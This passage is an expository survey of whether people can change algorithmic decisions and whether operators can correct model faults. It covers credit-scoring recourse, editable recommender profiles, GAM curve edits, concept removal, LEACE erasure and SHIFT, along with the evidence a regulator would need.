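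Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, question whether a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Raising one's income, for instance, might require a new job. If the lender also counts time with the current employer, the new job could lower the applicant's score on that feature. The software that generates the explanation would not account for this unless someone had specified that the two features are linked.

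They also doubt that a lender can tell from its data how hard a change would be for an applicant. A parent with high rent may struggle to get their credit use below 10%, even if many other borrowers have done so. Paying off the card might use up money needed for car repairs, and without the car the parent could lose their job. A lender could give better advice if it asked about these circumstances, but applicants would then have to reveal more about their lives to a company that had just rejected them.

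Some people cannot be given useful advice on how to change a decision. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) studied models that give a person the same answer whatever that person does. Suppose a second applicant has the same record as the first, plus a payment more than 90 days late, which turns +6 points into −30. The score falls to 523, 47 points short of the cut-off. The best changes in the table would add only 20 points, 15 from credit use and 5 from income. Even with the full scorecard, this applicant has to wait for the late payment to stop counting.

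Kothari and colleagues test for this by listing every combination of features a person could reach and running the model on each. If the model rejects them all, the person has no recourse. The example has only nine combinations, from three levels of credit use and three levels of income. Kothari and colleagues also found that common methods for generating advice can recommend impossible changes or miss changes that would work.

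The test uses only the model's decisions, so it works on boosted trees as well as on a scorecard. It also requires a manageable list of things a person could change. A lender with a scorecard has such a list, so it can find out before launch how many applicants could do nothing to get approved, though some of those refusals may be justified by repeated defaults. With a transformer that reads raw payments, the lender might find one future payment history that leads to approval, but it could never try enough histories to prove that none would.

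### Editing a recommender's view of a person

People seldom want to appeal against a single recommended song or video. They are more likely to object to what a platform has inferred about their tastes, so it is more useful to ask whether they can see and change those inferences. Someone whose posts reach few people has a more serious complaint. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they demote a post for breaking their rules, but not when a model such as Phoenix ranks it low because it predicts that few people will be interested.

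*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski et al., 2022) proposes that a recommender describe each user's tastes in ordinary text and base its recommendations on that text. A user could read "enjoys slow crime dramas", delete it and get different suggestions. An edit may do nothing, however, if an embedding still determines the ranking and the text only summarises it. The paper sets out a research direction and does not test whether users benefit.

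*Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendation* (Mysore and colleagues, 2023) describes a working version. The system selects a short list of readable concepts from the documents a person has read, then learns a vector for each concept from those documents. Users can remove a concept or ask for recommendations from particular ones. This appears to be the document recommender that Furby and colleagues described, in which users' edits improved accuracy. Users edit the profile through the concept names while the learned vectors do most of the matching, so a platform can use both readable profiles and embeddings. However, the users were choosing research papers, and people scrolling through short videos may be less willing to maintain a profile.

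Instagram introduced a similar control for its short videos, called "Your Algorithm", in December 2025. It shows people topics inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove some. There seems to be no independent test of how much an edit changes what people see. The list also may not contain everything the recommender has learned, so someone who removes "dieting" can't tell whether other signals will keep bringing similar videos.

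An experiment on YouTube's older controls suggests that such doubts are reasonable. For the Mozilla Foundation report *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) recruited 22,722 people who installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group, and no feedback for the control group. They then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

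| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The most effective control applied to a specific channel, which YouTube could stop recommending. Clicking "Not interested" left the recommender to infer what the person disliked about the video, and most of the unwanted recommendations continued. A topic control like Instagram's probably falls between the two, because the user names the topic but a model still classifies the videos.

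## Whether operators can correct a fault once it is found

A YouTube user who rejects a video can't control how the recommender adjusts in response, but YouTube's engineers can change the recommender itself. If a regulator ordered a correction, the operator also has to show that it worked.

### Redrawing one curve

In an additive model, an engineer can redraw one feature's curve and leave the others exactly as they were. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe GAM Changer, a tool for doing this on screen. (GAM stands for generalised additive model.)

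A doctor on the team used the tool to edit a model that predicts which children in hospital need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 patients, and the model's AUC was 0.865. Its risk curve for body temperature was roughly flat from 100 to 104°F, apart from a dip between 103 and 104°F. A child at 103.5°F therefore got a lower risk score than an otherwise identical child at 102°F, which makes little medical sense. The team suspected that doctors had often waited to see whether fever medicine worked, so any sepsis treatment came too late to count in the data. The doctor selected the dip and levelled it with the neighbouring part of the curve.

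The tool can also draw a straight line between two points, set part of a curve to zero, or make part of it rise steadily while changing it as little as possible. The doctor used the last option to remove several smaller dips above 104°F, worried that a child might die because their temperature fell in one.

Because the model sums its curves to make a prediction, editing part of a curve changes predictions only for people in that range, and the tool shows who they are. In the pneumonia model, for example, the predicted risk of death dropped sharply after age 100. The team raised that part of the curve to the level for slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, disproportionately women. The model then wrongly classified two more survivors as likely to die, and its overall accuracy fell by 0.0004.

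An edit that lowers accuracy on old records may still be correct. Wang and colleagues removed the asthma effect from the pneumonia model, so asthma neither raises nor lowers the predicted risk. The edited model will probably predict too many deaths among the asthma patients in the old records, because intensive care had kept their death rate low. For the same reason, operators cannot learn from the records what the death rate would be without that care. Wang and colleagues call the edit a step in the right direction and say further experiments are needed.

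Where an editor changes a model, their judgement replaces the data, and editors can disagree. Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a loan model that gave applicants with very little debt a lower score than those with slightly more. Five thought the pattern made sense, since people with little debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because they thought a lender should not punish people for having no debt. One participant warned that anyone could use the tool to add whatever relationship they wanted. The tool logs every edit with a time and a message, which would help an auditor find out when and why someone changed the model, but not whether the change was justified.

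### Deleting a feature and removing its influence

Some of the data scientists already fixed strange curves in their jobs by deleting the whole feature and retraining the model. Other features can then take over its influence. In the earlier two-feature example, the weight on the permitted feature rose from 0.3 to 0.7 when the lender dropped the other and retrained the model.

An engineer can avoid this by training the model with both features and then setting the unwanted one's effect to zero, without retraining. The other feature keeps its weight of 0.3. If two groups differ on that feature, their scores will still differ, but the feature no longer stands in for the removed one. If the pneumonia team had dropped asthma and retrained, a related condition such as chronic lung disease might have picked up part of asthma's effect, and the doctors would have had to find the same fault again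 in that condition's effect.

The operator needs data on the unwanted feature to do this, which US lenders usually lack for race and gender.

### Removing a concept from a bottleneck model

When a radiologist corrects a concept for one patient, a concept bottleneck model changes its prediction for that patient but may repeat the mistake on the next. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested ways to correct the model itself.

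One of their data sets has 4,795 training images of birds, with backgrounds that give misleading clues. Of the 1,113 waterbirds, 1,057 appear against water, and 3,498 of the 3,682 landbirds appear against land. Another data set contains cats and dogs, photographed indoors or outdoors. Six computer science graduate students looked through the models' concepts and marked those that seemed irrelevant to the animal, such as "beach". Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, then has four steps:

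1. Remove the marked concepts from the final formula.
2. Use the old model to score every training image on the marked concepts.
3. Shuffle the animal labels at random, which breaks their link with the backgrounds, and train a classifier to distinguish shuffled pairs of scores and labels from real ones. If the classifier gives an image's real pair a probability p of being shuffled, the image gets a weight of p ÷ (1 − p).
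4. Blend pictures of the marked concepts into images with low weights, leave the labels alone, and retrain the model on the weighted images.

One participant's choices gave waterbirds on land an average weight of 7.1 and waterbirds on water 0.6. Retraining therefore put a strong emphasis on getting the unusual cases right.

The table gives each model's accuracy on the combination of animal and background it handled worst. The patch model (PIP-Net) uses parts of images as concepts, and the word model (Post-hoc CBM) uses written concepts.

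| Correction | Birds, patch model | Cats and dogs, patch model | Birds, word model | Cats and dogs, word model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Remove concepts | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Remove and retrain on the same images | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Remove and retrain with new weights only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

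Removing concepts without retraining helped the patch model slightly but made the word model much worse. The word model used only 10 to 30 concepts and had relied heavily on backgrounds, so it had few concepts left. Ordinary retraining brought the fault back through other background concepts. After participants removed concepts such as "beach", "harbor" and "lake", the word model learned to use "water" instead, and "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. After CBDebug, the most important concepts described birds, for example "duck-like body".

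These gains are uneven. The word model's 51.9% on birds has a standard deviation of 16 points across sessions. In another test, on hair colour, the language model GPT-3.5 chose the concepts to remove. CBDebug then raised the worst group's accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

Enouen and Galhotra also tried two retraining methods that need no named concepts. The better one raised the patch model's worst-group accuracy to 75.4% on birds and 56.0% on cats and dogs. Knowing which concepts to remove added about four more points on birds and one on cats and dogs, and both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The word model's faults were unusually easy to name because the researchers had put background words on its concept list. Even so, when two participants reviewed the same word model, their choices agreed only about half the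 time.

### Erasing a property from an embedding

An embedding has no named part to remove, so engineers look for a direction that carries the unwanted property. In early work on word embeddings, which give every word a vector, researchers measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector pointed along the line from "she" to "he". One correction removed that component from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", which eliminated their bias by the same measure.

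*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that most of the gender bias in word embeddings remained after a correction meant to remove it. Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that were most biased before the correction, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them, and used it to predict which gender the other 4,000 had originally leaned towards. The classifier was right for 88.9% of them, compared with 98.3% before the correction. For another method, which tries to concentrate gender in one coordinate that engineers can then drop, it was right for 96.5%. The vector for "nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it could still be close to the vectors for words such as "receptionist" and "caregiver". The developers had checked the correction with the same measure they used to design it, so it was almost certain to pass.

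*LEACE* (2023) offers a mathematical guarantee. It proves that a linear model cannot use an embedding x to predict a property better than by giving everyone the same answer if, and only if, the average embedding is the same in every class. For gender recorded as two classes, the condition is

average of x among women = average of x among men

A linear model's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average embedding. If two groups have the same average embedding, the model therefore gives both the same average output. Under the standard convex error measures, such as the one that logistic regression minimises, any variation around that average only adds to the model's expected error. The method makes the smallest change to the embeddings that gives the groups the same average.

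A nonlinear model may still recover the property. Suppose an embedding has a single coordinate, which is 0 for every man, −1 for half the women and +1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both groups, so logistic regression learns nothing, but a rule that checks whether the coordinate differs from 0 identifies every woman.

The researchers tested the method on BERT's embeddings of short biographies, using a classifier that predicts each person's profession. The typical gap between how often it correctly identified men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

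*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why equal averages are not enough. The study used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Its aim was to produce embeddings that reveal whether a patient has a collapsed lung but not whether the patient has a chest tube, which is evidence of earlier treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A perfect diagnostic score, 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, would therefore average 0.88 in the tube group and 0.11 in the other. Equalizing these averages while keeping the same gap between sick and healthy patients would require lowering every score in the tube group by 0.77. Among patients with a collapsed lung, the score would then reveal who has a tube.

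He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear models whenever the property and the task are associated. They also tested a variant that equalises the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung.

| AUC for predicting | Original embeddings | After LEACE | After the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
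| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear model | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The variant did much less damage to the linear diagnosis, but neither correction hid the tube. The LEACE version would still have passed two common audits. The first was a linear probe for the tube, which scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the correction. The mathematics guarantees that score, so it is no evidence about new patients. The second was a stronger attack on new patients, without access to their diagnoses. Its score of 0.804 looked harmless because the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. With an older correction, a nonlinear attacker who knew the diagnosis did better than with no correction at all.

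He and colleagues found the same weakness in photographs of faces. After LEACE, linear models recovered an erased attribute from new photographs with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, but nonlinear models reached 0.86 to 0.90. An operator that feeds its embeddings into a neural network should therefore not treat LEACE as proof that the network can't use the erased attribute.

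### Deleting directions that a person judges irrelevant

LEACE needs labels for the property it erases. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted property that nobody has labelled or even suspected. SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders to split a language model's internal vectors into directions, then estimates how much setting each direction's activation to zero would change the output. A person inspects the most influential directions and deletes those that seem irrelevant to the task.

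They tested it on a classifier that had to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The table shows results on balanced data. "Worst group" means the one of the four combinations of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Worst group | Answer matches gender |
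|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

SHIFT is a striking success for interpreting a representation after it has been learned. Retraining the classifier helped here, presumably because SHIFT had left little gender information for it to pick up again. But reliance on gender is an easy fault to recognise, and the language model had only 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues also needed biographies of female professors and male nurses to show that the correction worked, although they had made the correction without them.

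Later researchers automated the method and turned it into a test of sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) defines the score as

score = (accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, the human-guided SHIFT result would score (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a related automated test on a language model with about 2 billion parameters. The score was 0.17 after deleting ten directions and 0.35 after 500. The two tests used different tasks and chose directions differently, so these figures don't show that a careful person would do as badly. Chanin also found that the score could fall as an autoencoder received more training, and concluded that researchers should not use it to compare autoencoders,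 so it is hard to tell whether better autoencoders are making this kind of correction more reliable.

Other work has made the search easier. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer directions and much less computing time than SHIFT on the same biographies, though a person still picks out the directions related to gender. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that uses no labels and looks for the unwanted direction in the changes that further training makes to a model's weights. Its guarantee covers accidental correlations in the training data but not natural ones. The guarantee would therefore offer little assurance to a lender whose model uses late payments partly as a proxy for age, if younger people really pay late more often.

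### Retraining on different data and adjusting outputs

An operator can also try to correct a system without interpreting it, by changing the training data and retraining the model. As Amsterdam found, this may narrow one gap and widen others. Retraining can change any part of a model, so the operator should run the old and new versions on the same people and list every decision that differs. This comparison works equally well for a scorecard or a transformer. But an operator that edits a curve knows before running anything that only people in the edited range can be affected.

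Adjusting the outputs is simpler still. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 10% risk of default for every borrower in a group, but only 8% of them default. The difference in log-odds is 0.245, so on a scale where 20 points double the odds, the lender can correct the average by adding 7 points (28.85 × 0.245) to the score of everyone in the group. The lender needs to know who belongs to the group and who defaulted, but not what any input means. X's rule against repeated authors adjusts an output in the same way.

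Adding the same number of points to every score in a group leaves the order of borrowers within it unchanged, so it will not fix a model that is wrong about only some of them. A hospital could not repair the dip in the sepsis curve this way unless it already knew which temperatures to adjust. For a US lender, giving women 7 extra points would also be disparate treatment. Because the adjustment leaves the cause of the error in place, the right number of points may shift as the lender's customers change.

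### What a regulator could check

A regulator that orders a correction needs different evidence for each method.

| Correction | Evidence that the fault has gone | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a curve in an additive model | The old and new versions of the curve | The new curve may be wrong, or another feature may have a similar effect |
| Remove a concept and retrain | Accuracy for each group on labelled test cases | Another concept may replace it, or the scores may leak the same information |
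| Erase a property with LEACE | Equal averages, plus attacks by nonlinear models within each outcome group | A stronger attack may succeed, and averages may differ for new people |
| Delete sparse autoencoder directions | Results on cases where the property and the right answer diverge | The autoencoder may have missed part of the property |
| Retrain on changed data or adjust outputs | Error rates by group on new cases | Groups that nobody measured may be worse off |

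Only the edited curve allows a complete check of what changed in the model. Each of the sepsis model's curves has at most 256 steps, so a regulator could compare every step before and after the edit and confirm that all the other curves are identical. This would be strong evidence that the operator made only the agreed change. It would not show that children are safer, so Wang and colleagues planned to monitor the edited model in a large hospital.

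Evidence about the other corrections, and about how an edited curve affects people, has to come from a sample. Suppose a system wrongly flags 15% of men and 18.3% of women, a relative difference of 22% like the one in Amsterdam's pilot. A regulator would need results for about 2,000 men and 2,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with the usual statistical test. Finding no gap in a smaller sample is weak evidence that the correction worked. Amsterdam's pilot had fewer than 1,600 people in total.
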